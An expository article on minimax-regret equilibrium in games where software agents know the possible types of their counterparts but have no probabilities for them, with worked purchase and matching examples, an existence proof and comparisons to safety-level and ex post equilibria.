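# Minimising regret in games among AI agents when counterparts' objectives are unknown and have no probabilities

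## What is a game in which objectives are unknown and carry no probabilities?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. In its standard models, each party either knows what the others want or assigns probabilities to what they might want. A smaller literature in economics and computer science studies games in which a party can list the objectives its counterpart might have but cannot tell how likely each one is. One proposal is for such a party to limit its regret, the gap between what it received and the most it could have received had it known its counterpart's objective. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2004) develops this proposal for software agents that trade and bargain online for people and firms. Such an agent may know only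 that another's valuation of a good lies between two bounds.

### A purchase with one unknown

Suppose a purchasing agent wants to buy a batch of parts worth 90 to its owner from another developer's selling agent. The buyer knows that supplying the batch costs the seller between 20 and 60, but has no statistics on sellers of this kind and no past dealings with this one. The buyer names a single price, and the seller accepts or refuses. If the seller refuses, both gain nothing. If it accepts a price of 60, the buyer gains 30 and the seller gains 60 minus its cost.

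An *action* is a choice a player can make: a price for the buyer, a yes or a no for the seller. A player's *payoff*, or utility, is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. A *mixed strategy* is a lottery over actions, such as tossing a coin to decide whether to offer 20 or 60. A player's *type* is its private information, here the seller's cost. Since private information can usually be expressed as a difference in the player's payoffs, Hyafil and Boutilier often treat the type as the utility function itself.

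A *type-dependent strategy* is a plan that assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to every type the player might have. For example, a seller's plan might be to accept any price that covers its cost. The seller would then accept an offer of 30 if its cost were 20, but refuse it if its cost were 60. The buyer doesn't know the seller's type, so it has to consider what the plan assigns to every type.

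If both sides knew the cost, the usual solution would be a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own. If the known cost is 20 and the seller accepts any price that covers it, the buyer offers 20 and keeps 70. The seller would refuse a lower offer, and a higher one would waste the buyer's money. The seller breaks even at 20, so it gains nothing by refusing. If the known cost is 60, the buyer offers 60 for the same reasons. But here the buyer does not know which of these games it is playing.

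### Harsanyi's answer: probabilities that everyone shares

The standard treatment of this problem goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. His *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) describes two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs or financial resources. A firm's best price depends on what it believes about its rival's costs, what it believes the rival believes about the firm's costs, and so on without end. A model that tracked every layer would need probabilities over payoffs, probabilities over those probabilities, and further layers above them.

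Harsanyi cut the regress short by adding a lottery. Before play begins, "Nature" draws a type for every player from a single probability distribution. All players know the distribution, but each sees only its own draw. A *prior* is a probability distribution over types that a player holds before play; it is a *common prior* if all players share it and know that they do. Each player then updates the prior on its own type. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a set of type-dependent strategies in which every type of every player maximises its expected payoff, given the others' strategies. For player *i* with type θ*i*, that expected payoff is

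Σ Pr(θ₋*i* | θ*i*) · *u*ᵢ(σᵢ(θ*i*), σ₋*i*(θ₋*i*), θ*i*),

where the sum runs over the possible types θ₋*i* of everyone else, σ stands for the strategies and *u*ᵢ is the player's payoff.

Suppose the seller's cost is either 20 or 60. Only those two prices are worth offering, since any price from 21 to 59 attracts the same seller as 20 while costing the buyer more. An offer of 60 earns the buyer 30 for certain. An offer of 20 earns 70 if the cost is low and nothing if it is high. If *q* is the probability of a low cost, the buyer should offer 20 when 70*q* exceeds 30, which means *q* is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Raising the prior probability of a low cost from 40 to 45 per cent therefore changes the buyer's best offer from 60 to 20.

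The source of *q* is crucial. Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of lecture notes, calls the common prior a strong assumption and explains that it allows two players' beliefs to differ only if they received different information. Two developers who formed different impressions of the market from the same information would violate it.

### Taking the prior away

A *pre-Bayesian game* is Harsanyi's model without the probabilities. It has players, actions, types, and payoffs that depend on the types, but it replaces the prior with a *type set*, the types a player considers possible. Each player learns its own type, and its strategy still assigns an action to each type it might have. The lecture chapter *Pre-Bayesian Games* describes each combination of types as fixing one ordinary game, so two players who each have two possible types could be in any of four ordinary games and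 don't know which.

The type set can still carry information. Hyafil and Boutilier let a player's own type rule out some types of the others. For instance, a buyer with a rush order might know that no seller can fill it for less than 35. The unknown may also be something other than a utility function. In *Resource Selection Games with Unknown Number of Players*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz studied players who choose among shared resources that cost more as more players use them, without knowing how many others are competing.

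Anyone searching for this literature has to try several names. Ashlagi and colleagues remark that such games had no name until recently, and list alternatives including "distribution-free games", "games in informational form" and Hyafil and Boutilier's "strict type uncertainty". Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, calls them "games with type ambiguity" and notes that decision theorists use "ambiguity", "complete ignorance" and "Knightian uncertainty" for the same condition.

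The buyer in a pre-Bayesian game has no *q*, which is different from giving each of the two costs a probability of one half. A buyer who did that would be an ordinary Bayesian with *q* at 50 per cent, and would offer 20. Nehama treats the absence of probabilities as an extreme case, and adds that a player should be expected to use any information from which it could form a belief.

Without a prior, nobody can compute the sum in the formula above, so an agent cannot maximise its expected payoff. An older solution, the *ex post equilibrium*, needs no probabilities because it is a set of strategies that remain best responses whatever the types turn out to be. But according to Ashlagi and colleagues, such equilibria rarely exist. The purchase has none in which the seller accepts exactly those prices that cover its cost, because the buyer's best offer is 20 against one type and 60 against the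 other, so the buyer needs another way to rank its offers.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Two rules from the theory of individual decisions do this without probabilities. *Maximin* ranks each action by its worst payoff and takes the action whose worst payoff is highest. *Minimax regret* works with differences. The *regret* of an action *a* in a state *s* is the best payoff available in that state minus the payoff of *a*:

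*R*(*a*, *s*) = max over *a′* of *u*(*a′*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*).

The *maximum regret* of *a* is the largest value of *R*(*a*, *s*) over all states considered possible, and under the rule the agent chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret. In the purchase example, the states are the seller's two possible costs, and the seller accepts any price that covers its cost.

| Buyer's offer | Payoff if cost is 20 | Payoff if cost is 60 | Worst payoff | Regret if cost is 20 | Regret if cost is 60 | Maximum regret |
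|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Under maximin the buyer offers 60, because that guarantees a gain of 30, while an offer of 20 could gain nothing. Under minimax regret the buyer offers 20, because the maximum regret is then 30, from missing a deal with a seller who has high costs, compared with 40 for an offer of 60, from overpaying a seller who has low costs.

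The buyer can lower its maximum regret further by randomising. If it offers 20 with probability 4/7 and 60 with probability 3/7, its expected regret is about 17 whether the seller's cost is low or high. The buyer chooses these probabilities itself, and they don't represent a belief about the seller. Randomising doesn't help under maximin, because any chance of offering 20 lowers the buyer's expected payoff against a high-cost seller.

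The answer changes in the original case, where the seller's cost could lie anywhere in a range. Suppose the buyer offers *x*, which is below 60. If the seller accepts, the buyer may have overpaid by as much as *x* − 20. If the seller refuses, its cost may have been just above *x*, and the buyer has missed a gain of nearly 90 − *x*. These two amounts are equal at *x* = 55, where each is 35, while an offer of 60 risks overpaying by 40. Among single prices, minimax regret therefore leads to an offer of 55, while maximin still leads to 60. By offering 55, the buyer accepts the risk that the seller's cost is higher and it refuses.

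Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give a starker pair of options. The first yields 0 in one state and 20 in the other, while the second yields 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second option because its worst payoff is 1 rather than 0. Minimax regret selects the first because its largest regret is 1, compared with 10 for the second. If the 10 is raised to 19.5, the second option's largest regret falls to 0.5, so minimax regret also selects the second option. Maximin's choice stays the same because it depends only on the worst payoffs.

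A drawback of sensitivity to differences is that the choice between two actions can depend on a third that nobody takes. Suppose the buyer can also use a second supplier, who has cheap stock mainly when the first seller's costs are high. Using this supplier brings the buyer 10 in the low-cost state and 45 in the high-cost state. The maximum regret of offering 20 then rises from 30 to 45, while that of offering 60 stays at 40 and that of using the second supplier is 60. If the buyer cannot randomise, it now switches from offering 20 to offering 60, even though it does not use the second supplier. Puppe and Schlag show that maximin satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that forbids such reversals. Minimax regret satisfies only a weaker version, which covers added options that are not the sole best choice in any state.

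The two rules grew out of statistics. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces them to Abraham Wald, who from 1939 proposed that a statistician without a prior should choose as if Nature wanted to do the most harm. In a 1951 review, Leonard Savage distinguished the rule based on plain payoffs, which he dismissed as ultra-pessimistic, from the rule based on loss relative to the best available act, later renamed regret. He thought an individual always has some probabilities to work with, and he defended the regret rule mainly for groups whose members hold different probabilities, as a compromise that overrides no member's opinion too badly. On that reading, a new option can reverse the group's choice without paradox, because the group may reach a different compromise. By 1961 Savage had given up on the rule as a foundation for statistics and called the minimax theory an acknowledged failure.

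Some versions of the theory treat regret as an emotion. In *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, Bonanno (2021) considers a person who wants to avoid feeling regret later, and points out that the usual rule assumes this person will learn the true state. He counts regret only where the person comes to know that another action would have done better. This change reverses the choice in the two-cost purchase, because a buyer whose offer of 60 succeeds never learns whether 20 would have been enough and so has nothing to regret, while a buyer whose offer of 20 fails knows exactly what it missed. Pre-Bayesian games keep the usual rule, so regret is a difference in payoffs calculated from the counterpart's true type, whether or not the player ever learns it.

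### Type, strategy and frequency

In the table above, the seller accepted any price that covered its cost, and the buyer knew this. This assumption separates three things a player may not know: the counterpart's type, the counterpart's strategy, and how often each type occurs.

A buyer might learn from a leaked invoice that the seller's cost is 20 and still not know whether the seller will hold out for 50. The buyer then knows the seller's type but not its strategy. If the seller's developer instead publishes the acceptance rule and keeps the cost secret, the buyer knows how the seller's strategy depends on its type, but not which type it faces. Hyafil and Boutilier's minimax-regret equilibrium, in which every type of every player minimises its maximum regret against the others' plans, applies to this second case. A different concept with the same name treats the strategies as unknown too.

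A player that has both a list of types and a prior can still go wrong if the types occur with different frequencies than the prior assumes. Aggarwal and How (2026), in *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, study a capture-the-flag game on a network in which one team knows where its flag is and the other has only a prior, say 60 per cent for the right-hand site and 40 per cent for the left. Plans tuned to that prior become exploitable if the true proportions differ, and the informed team may be the one that shifts them. In a version with three sites, they imagine the probabilities changing from 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to 0, 0.05 and 0.95, which makes the prior wrong even though the list of sites is still correct. A pre-Bayesian player avoids this error because it doesn't use a prior, but it also forgoes the information an accurate prior would provide.

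Machine learning uses "regret" in a different sense. External regret is the payoff that a learning algorithm loses over many rounds compared with the best fixed action in hindsight, and it involves no comparison across a counterpart's possible types. Aggarwal and How point out that counterfactual regret minimisation, a well-known method, is designed to compute Nash equilibria and does not extend naturally to their problem of limiting regret over uncertain types.

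## How does minimax-regret equilibrium work?

In the purchase of parts, only the seller had private information, and the buyer knew how each type of seller would respond to an offer. Often both sides have private information, and each side's best plan depends on the other's. To solve such games, we need a way for each player to compare its options without probabilities and an assumption about what it expects the others to do. Hyafil and Boutilier replace Harsanyi's way of comparing options but keep his assumption about what players expect of each other.

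### From regret to equilibrium

The definition starts with a set *T* of type profiles, each listing one type for every player. *T*(θ*i*) is the set of combinations of the other players' types that a player of type θ*i* still considers possible.

Suppose the other players follow the type-dependent strategies σ₋*i* and have the types θ₋*i*. The regret of strategy σᵢ for a player of type θ*i* is then

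*R*ᵢ(σᵢ | θ*i*, θ₋*i*, σ₋*i*) = max over σ′ᵢ of [*u*ᵢ(σ′ᵢ(θ*i*), σ₋*i*(θ₋*i*), θ*i*) − *u*ᵢ(σᵢ(θ*i*), σ₋*i*(θ₋*i*), θ*i*)].

Regret is the most the player could have gained by switching to another strategy σ′ᵢ if it had known the others' types and they had still acted as planned. If any player randomises, *u*ᵢ is the expected payoff.

The player doesn't know θ₋*i*, so it looks for the combination of types that would make its regret largest:

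*MR*ᵢ(σᵢ | θ*i*, *T*, σ₋*i*) = max over θ₋*i* in *T*(θ*i*) of *R*ᵢ(σᵢ | θ*i*, θ₋*i*, σ₋*i*).

This is the maximum regret of σᵢ. It is the regret the player would have if an adversary who knew σᵢ chose the others' types to maximise that regret. The adversary can choose only types in the type set, and each type then acts according to its plan.

A *minimax best response* to σ₋*i* is a strategy σᵢ* that satisfies, for every type θ*i* the player might have,

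σᵢ* ∈ arg min over σᵢ of *MR*ᵢ(σᵢ | θ*i*, *T*, σ₋*i*),

where "arg min" means the set of strategies with the smallest maximum regret. In words, whatever type the player turns out to have, no other mixture of actions would give that type a smaller maximum regret. A *minimax-regret equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a minimax best response to the others.

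Minimax-regret equilibrium differs from Bayesian Nash equilibrium only in that each player minimises its largest regret over the others' types instead of maximising its average payoff. Each player still knows what every type of every counterpart would do. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) therefore describes the concept as a hybrid that applies regret to the others' types and Nash equilibrium to their strategies.

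Minimax-regret equilibrium includes two older concepts as special cases. If each player has only one possible type, a best response brings a player's regret to zero, so a minimax-regret equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. An ex post equilibrium is a minimax-regret equilibrium in which every type's maximum regret is zero, because no player would want to change strategy even after learning all the types. Where no ex post equilibrium exists, the maximum regrets measure how far the players fall short of one.

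In the two-cost purchase, a seller that accepts any price that covers its cost has no regret, whatever the buyer offers. The buyer's mixture of offers of 20 and 60 is a minimax best response to that seller, with a maximum regret of about 17. The two strategies therefore form a minimax-regret equilibrium.

### A game with private information on both sides

The lecture chapter *Pre-Bayesian Games* and Apt's *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) contain a game with no ex post equilibrium. Two players each choose C or D at the same time. Player 1 has type U or B, player 2 has type L or R, and all four combinations are possible. Each player's payoff depends on both actions and its own type.

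| Player, type and action | Payoff if the other plays C | Payoff if the other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, type U, plays C | 2 | 0 |
| Player 1, type U, plays D | 3 | 1 |
| Player 1, type B, plays C | 1 | 3 |
| Player 1, type B, plays D | 0 | 2 |
| Player 2, type L, plays C | 2 | 0 |
| Player 2, type L, plays D | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2, type R, plays C | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2, type R, plays D | 0 | 2 |

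Whatever player 2 does, player 1 earns 1 more from D than from C if it is type U, and 1 more from C than from D if it is type B. So type U plays D and type B plays C.

Player 2 wants to match player 1's action. Player 2's type L gains more from matching on C, and its type R from matching on D. If player 2 knew player 1's type, it would play D against U and C against B. But its strategy can depend only on its own type, so no strategy is a best response in both cases. Randomising does not produce an ex post equilibrium either, because player 2 would have to play its Nash equilibrium strategy in each of the four ordinary games. Each game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose the same action with certainty.

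To find the minimax best response of type L, let *q* be the probability that it plays C. Against type U, which plays D, the best reply is D, with a payoff of 1. The mixture earns 1 − *q*, so its regret is *q*. Against type B, which plays C, the best reply is C, with a payoff of 2. The mixture earns 2*q*, so its regret is 2(1 − *q*). Raising *q* increases the regret against U and reduces the regret against B. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal:

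*q* = 2(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 2/3.

Type L plays C with probability 2/3, and its maximum regret is 2/3. Its maximum regret would be 1 if it always played C and 2 if it always played D.

For type R, the same steps give a regret of 2*q* against U and 1 − *q* against B, which are equal at *q* = 1/3. So type R plays C with probability 1/3, and its maximum regret is again 2/3. Player 1 has no regret. Player 1's actions don't depend on what player 2 does, and each type of player 2 has only one minimax best response, so the game has exactly one minimax-regret equilibrium.

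| Types | Player 1 plays | Probability that player 2 plays C | Player 1's expected payoff | Player 2's expected payoff | Player 2's payoff if it knew player 1's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U and L | D | 2/3 | 7/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| U and R | D | 1/3 | 5/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| B and L | C | 2/3 | 5/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| B and R | C | 1/3 | 7/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Player 2 falls short of its fully informed payoff by 2/3 in every row. Player 1 gains from secrecy, because it would earn only 1 in every row if player 2 knew its type. Asking player 1 for its type wouldn't solve player 2's problem, because player 1 has a reason to lie. Type U earns more when player 2 plays C, so it would like to pass for type B, while type B earns more when player 2 plays D, so it would like to pass for type U.

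The figure of 2/3 is an average over player 2's randomisation. When type L meets type B, it plays C two times in three and loses nothing, and plays D one time in three and loses 2. The mixture protects a player less than the figure suggests if the player cares about its actual loss in a single encounter.

Aggarwal and How prove a guarantee for the uninformed team's expected payoff in their capture-the-flag game, with the other team's strategy held fixed. The payoff falls short by at most the team's maximum regret, compared with what the team would earn if it could respond to each type separately. This holds for any distribution of types, so the team does not need to know how often each type occurs.

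Suppose type L meets type U in 90 per cent of its encounters. With full information it would earn 1.1 on average, and with the minimax-regret mixture it earns about 0.43, a difference of 2/3. A Bayesian player that knew the 90 per cent figure would always play D and earn 0.9, while one that wrongly believed the types were equally common would always play C and earn 0.2. The mixture earns about twice as much as the player with the badly wrong prior, but less than half as much as the one with the accurate prior.

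### The best response as a linear programme

Equalising regrets by hand becomes awkward with more actions and more types, because it is no longer obvious which regrets should be equal. A *linear programme*, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, avoids the guesswork, and standard software can solve it. For type L, let δ be a cap on regret. The programme is to choose *q* and δ so as to minimise δ, subject to

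- *q* ≤ δ (regret against type U),
- 2(1 − *q*) ≤ δ (regret against type B),
- 0 ≤ *q* ≤ 1.

Adding twice the first inequality to the second cancels the terms in *q* and gives 2 ≤ 3δ. The cap δ must therefore be at least 2/3, and *q* = 2/3 achieves this minimum.

In the general case, let *v*(*a*, θ₋*i*) be the player's expected payoff from action *a* when the others have types θ₋*i* and act as planned. Let *v**(θ₋*i*) be the largest of these payoffs over all actions. The player chooses a probability *p*(*a*) for each action and a cap δ, and minimises δ subject to

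*v**(θ₋*i*) − Σ *p*(*a*) · *v*(*a*, θ₋*i*) ≤ δ for every θ₋*i* in *T*(θ*i*),

where the sum runs over actions and the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The left-hand side is the regret of the mixture against one combination of types, so the programme has one such inequality for each combination that the player considers possible.

That number can be large, with about 9.8 million combinations for ten counterparts of five possible types each. Hyafil and Boutilier, who need these best responses as a step in designing mechanisms, point to *constraint generation* as a way to avoid listing every combination. The player solves the programme with a few combinations, then searches for the one against which the resulting mixture has the most regret. If that regret exceeds the cap, the player adds the combination to the programme and solves it again. Once no combination gives regret above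 the cap, the mixture is a minimax best response to the full set.

The proof that no cap below 2/3 is possible gave the inequality for type U twice the weight of the one for type B. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and they form a probability distribution over player 1's types. If type L believed that player 1 had type U with probability 2/3, then C and D would each earn it 2/3 on average, and every mixture would have an expected regret of 2/3. Under any other belief, type L could get its expected regret below 2/3. The distribution is therefore the *least favourable prior*, the one under which the best strategy's expected regret is highest. It exists because the adversary can force the same maximum regret whether it chooses a single type or a distribution over types, an equivalence that Aggarwal and How also use.

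For type R, the least favourable prior is the reverse, with probability 1/3 on type U. The two types of player 2 therefore behave as if they held opposite opinions about player 1, although neither holds any. The least favourable prior alone does not determine either type's behaviour, because a Bayesian who held it would be indifferent between C and D.

The programme gives a best response to plans the player already knows. It was enough to solve Apt's game because player 1's actions do not depend on player 2's. When each side's plan depends on the other's, both sets of probabilities are unknown and are multiplied together in the payoffs, so the problem is no longer linear. Aggarwal and How approximate equilibria of small games with bilinear programmes, which contain such products. They describe computing minimax-regret equilibria in general adversarial team games as an open challenge.

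### Why an equilibrium always exists

Hyafil and Boutilier prove that every game with finitely many players, actions and types has a minimax-regret equilibrium if players may randomise. This condition is necessary because player 2 must randomise in the only equilibrium of Apt's game.

The proof depends on the shape of the maximum-regret graph. As type L raises its probability of playing C from 0 to 1, its maximum regret falls in a straight line from 2 to 2/3, then rises in another to 1. The graph is *piecewise linear*, meaning it consists of straight segments, and *convex*, meaning a line segment joining any two of its points never passes below it.

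In every finite game, with the others' plans held fixed, a player's expected payoff against one combination of types is linear in the probabilities it assigns to its actions. The best available payoff against that combination is constant, so regret, the difference between the two, is also linear. Maximum regret is the largest of finitely many such linear functions, so it is convex and piecewise linear.

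Suppose two different mixtures both have the smallest possible maximum regret, *m*. Because maximum regret is convex, any weighted average of the two has a maximum regret of at most *m*, and that regret cannot be less than *m*, so the average is also a minimax best response. This makes each player's set of minimax best responses convex. The set is also never empty, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its minimum.

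These facts let us apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used in 1950 for ordinary games. Each possible set of strategies for all the players is a point in a space whose coordinates are the probabilities that each type of each player gives to each action. This space is closed, bounded and convex. Each point has a set of minimax best responses to it. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some point belongs to its own set of best responses if these sets are non-empty and convex and satisfy a continuity condition called *upper hemicontinuity*. At such a point every player is already making a minimax best response to the others, so it is an equilibrium.

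Upper hemicontinuity means that if the others' plans approach a limit, and a player's best responses to those plans also approach a limit, then the second limit is a best response to the first. This holds because maximum regret changes continuously with everyone's probabilities.

The condition allows the best response to jump from one action to another, as long as every mixture of the two is also a best response at the jump. For example, suppose type L faces a counterpart with only one possible type, which plays C with probability *r*. Type L earns 2*r* from C and 1 − *r* from D, so its best response is D when *r* is below 1/3 and C when *r* is above 1/3. At 1/3, both actions and every mixture of them are equally good, so the set of best responses contains them all. If the set contained only C and D, it would not be convex and the theorem would not apply.

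The proof follows the classic one for Nash equilibrium, but randomisation has a different role. A player that maximises its expected payoff never needs to randomise, because if a mixture is optimal for it, so is each action in the mixture. In a Nash equilibrium, its probabilities keep the other players from wanting to change their strategies. In Apt's game, by contrast, type L is strictly better off by its own standard with its mixture than with either action alone. It randomises to protect itself against both types of player 1, even though player 1 doesn't respond to the mixture.

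The theorem does not cover infinite type sets, such as a seller whose cost can lie anywhere between 20 and 60. Hyafil and Boutilier expect that conditions similar to those for Bayesian games would work there, but they do not prove it. Aggarwal and How prove existence for a variant that combines regret with a rough prior. They allow infinitely many actions but also assume finitely many types.

### When an action is best whatever the others do

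A strategy is *dominant* if each type's action is a best response to everything the others might do. If a player has one, it doesn't need to know the others' plans. Hyafil and Boutilier define a regret version, in which a strategy is *minimax-dominant* if it is a minimax best response to every possible set of strategies of the other players. They state that equilibria in dominant strategies and in minimax-dominant strategies coincide, even though a minimax best response can leave a player with some regret.

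A strategy is minimax-dominant exactly when it is dominant. If each counterpart plays a fixed action whatever its type, the counterparts' types don't affect the player, whose payoff depends only on its own type and everyone's actions. The player then faces known behaviour, so a best response has zero maximum regret. A minimax-dominant strategy must also achieve zero, so it is a best response to those actions. This holds for every combination of the counterparts' actions, so the strategy is dominant. Conversely, a dominant strategy never has any regret, so it is minimax-dominant.

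Minimising regret thus makes no difference when a player has a dominant strategy. *A Primer on Strategic Games* gives the example of a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which makes bidding one's true valuation dominant. If the bidders' true valuations are 18, 21 and 24 and they bid truthfully, the third bidder wins, pays 21 and gains 3. If winners paid their own bids instead, that bidder would gain nothing by bidding 24 and 2 by bidding 22. Truthful bidding would no longer be dominant, and a bidder without a prior would need some other rule for choosing a bid.

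The argument relies on a player's payoff not depending on other players' types. Halpern and Pass note that Hyafil and Boutilier make this assumption, and that their definitions extend easily to games without it, but the result about dominance does not. Suppose a seller's only action is to hand over a sealed box, and the seller's type is the quality of the contents. A buyer who takes the box gains 1 if the contents are good and loses 1 if they are bad. Taking the box with probability 1/2 minimises the buyer's maximum regret, and since the seller has only one strategy, this mixture is minimax-dominant. It is not dominant, because taking the box for certain is better when the contents are good.

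### What a player has to know

To compute a minimax best response, a player needs to know its own payoffs, the types its counterparts might have, and the action or mixture each type would choose. It does not need to know how often the types occur. Its counterparts' payoffs matter only because they help it work out what each type would do.

Adding a type to the set can change a player's choice only if the new type behaves differently from those already in it. If player 1 had two more possible types that also played D, type L would face the same regrets and still play C with probability 2/3. A Bayesian that gave every type equal probability would switch from C to D. Omitting a type, however, can lead to a loss. If type L left B off its list, it would play D for certain, expecting no regret, and would lose 2 if it then met type B.

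The guarantee can also fail if the agent is wrong about a counterpart's plan. In the two-cost purchase, suppose a seller with a cost of 20 rejects any offer below 50. The buyer's best offer would then be 50, for a gain of 40, but its mixture earns about 13. Its regret is about 27 instead of 17, even though the seller's type was on the list.

In Apt's game, player 2 can work out player 1's plan if it believes that each type of player 1 will choose its dominant action, the one that always gives it a higher payoff. Where neither player has dominant actions, the equilibrium condition requires only that each player's plan minimise its maximum regret given the other's plan. It doesn't explain how the players learned each other's plans. Halpern and Pass see this as a weakness of Nash equilibrium in general, writing that knowledge of the others' strategies "seems unreasonable, especially in one-shot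 games". The objection also applies to Hyafil and Boutilier's concept, and it led Halpern and Pass, among others, to study players who are unsure of each other's strategies as well as their objectives.

### What a prediction contains

A minimax-regret equilibrium predicts an action or a mixture of actions for each type of each player. An observer can use these predictions to calculate the expected result for each combination of types, as in the table of four combinations above. The observer cannot calculate how often the players in that game will match, because that depends on how often each combination occurs, which is unknown.

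A game can also have several minimax-regret equilibria. If two agents each have one possible type and benefit only from choosing the same data format, they can settle on either format. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria and therefore minimax-regret equilibria, and the definition gives no reason to expect one over the other.

The problem remains when there is private information. The two-cost purchase has another equilibrium, in which both types of seller refuse every price below 60 and the buyer offers 60 for certain. Given the seller's plan, no other offer would do better against either type, so the buyer has no regret. Given the buyer's offer, neither type of seller has any regret, because both accept 60. The low-cost seller would refuse an offer of 30, even though accepting it would earn 10, but the buyer never makes that offer, so the refusal causes no regret.

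The buyer's maximum regret is zero in this equilibrium, compared with about 17 in the first, but the buyer isn't always better off. Against a high-cost seller it gains 30 instead of about 13, which is about 17 more. Against a low-cost seller it gains 30 instead of about 53, which is about 23 less. Regret is the gap between the buyer's result and the best it could have done against the seller's actual plan, so a buyer facing a stubborn seller can have no regret and still pay 60 for parts that cost 20 to supply.

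## How do other rules that need no prior differ in what they predict?

Other researchers kept Hyafil and Boutilier's assumption that players know each other's plans, but replaced minimax regret with a different rule. In Apt's game, that change alone reverses player 2's behaviour.

### Ex post equilibrium

In an ex post equilibrium, the strategies remain best responses whatever the types are:

*u*ᵢ(σᵢ(θ*i*), σ₋*i*(θ₋*i*), θ*i*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*a*, σ₋*i*(θ₋*i*), θ*i*) for every action *a*, every player *i* and every combination of types.

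If an action is best against every combination of types, predicting that a player will choose it is the strongest prediction available without a prior, because it doesn't depend on how the player deals with its ignorance. Such an action also has the highest worst-case payoff, so it satisfies maximin as well as minimax regret.

Such equilibria arise mainly in two ways. One is through dominant actions. *Pre-Bayesian Games* applies the concept in this way to mechanism design, the study of how to write a game's rules. If a designer asks participants to report their types, the possible reports are the actions, and the designer wants truth-telling to be dominant. Groves mechanisms, a family of payment rules that includes the second-price auction, achieve this.

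Ex post equilibria can also come from coordination. In the data-format example, if every type of both agents picked the same format, neither agent would change its choice after learning the other's type. But many games have neither dominant actions nor such a shared interest, and players in those games need a weaker standard.

### Safety-level equilibrium

A *safety-level equilibrium* applies maximin to the types. With the others' plans held fixed, each type chooses the action or mixture that achieves

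max over σᵢ of min over θ₋*i* in *T*(θ*i*) of *u*ᵢ(σᵢ(θ*i*), σ₋*i*(θ₋*i*), θ*i*).

Ashlagi and colleagues defined safety-level equilibrium for general pre-Bayesian games. They note that Aghassi and Bertsimas defined it independently in 2004 for games in which all players receive the same signal. If players may randomise, every finite game has a safety-level equilibrium, and the proof again uses Kakutani's theorem. Nehama proves the same result and adds that finding such an equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Finding a single best response is much easier, because it only requires solving a linear programme.

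In Apt's game, player 1 still plays its dominant actions, D for type U and C for type B. If player 2's type L plays C with probability *q*, it earns 1 − *q* on average against U and 2*q* against B. Its worst-case payoff is highest when these are equal, at *q* = 1/3, where it earns 2/3 against either type. Type R earns 2(1 − *q*) against U and *q* against B, so it plays C with probability 2/3 and also earns 2/3. Under minimax regret, type L plays C with probability 2/3 and type R with probability 1/3.

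The results differ because maximin equalises type L's payoffs against both types of player 1, while minimax regret equalises its losses. Matching player 1 on C is worth 2 to type L, and matching on D is worth 1. Type L must therefore match less often on C to equalise payoffs, but more often on C to equalise losses, because it loses more by missing a match there. The two rules exactly swap the probabilities of C and D because a failed match has a payoff of zero.

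The safety-level mixture earns type L 2/3 against everyone, while the minimax-regret mixture earns it 1/3 against U and 4/3 against B. The minimax-regret mixture therefore earns more on average if type B makes up more than a third of the players that type L meets, but type L doesn't know that proportion.

The safety-level mixture can also depend on payments the player cannot control. Suppose type L received an extra 1 whenever it met type U, whatever it did. Its payoffs would be 2 − *q* against U and 2*q* against B, and it would play C with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. Its regret at any given *q* would stay the same, because the bonus adds equally to what it earns and to the most it could have earned.

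### When players don't know how many others there are

Ashlagi and colleagues developed safety-level equilibrium for their resource games, in which each player chooses a resource, such as a server, knowing only that at most *n* players are present, including itself.

More users can only raise a resource's cost, so the worst case for any choice of resource is that all *n* players are present. Players who minimise their worst-case cost therefore act as if all *n* were certain to be present. There is exactly one safety-level equilibrium in which all players use the same mixed strategy, and it is the symmetric Nash equilibrium of the game with *n* players.

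Suppose at most five players choose between two servers. With *k* users, server A gives each user a loss of *k*, and server B gives each a loss of 2*k*. If the other four players each choose A with probability *p*, a player's expected loss is 1 + 4*p* at A and 2(1 + 4(1 − *p*)) at B. These are equal at *p* = 3/4, so that is the equilibrium.

Now suppose only two players are present. Each has an expected cost of 1.75 at the cheap server and 2.5 at the expensive one, which averages to 1.9375. If they had known there were only two of them, both would have chosen the cheap server, at a cost of 2 each. The same calculation for other numbers of players gives these costs.

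| Players present | Cost to each if they know the number | Cost to each if they know only the limit of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.9375 |
| 3 | 2.667 | 2.625 |
| 4 | 3.333 | 3.3125 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |

Ashlagi and colleagues prove that, with linear costs, not knowing the number of players hurts nobody as long as there are enough players that they would use every resource if they knew the number. In the example here, two players are just short of enough, but they still gain from not knowing. A lone player loses because it sometimes chooses a worse resource to avoid other players who aren't there.

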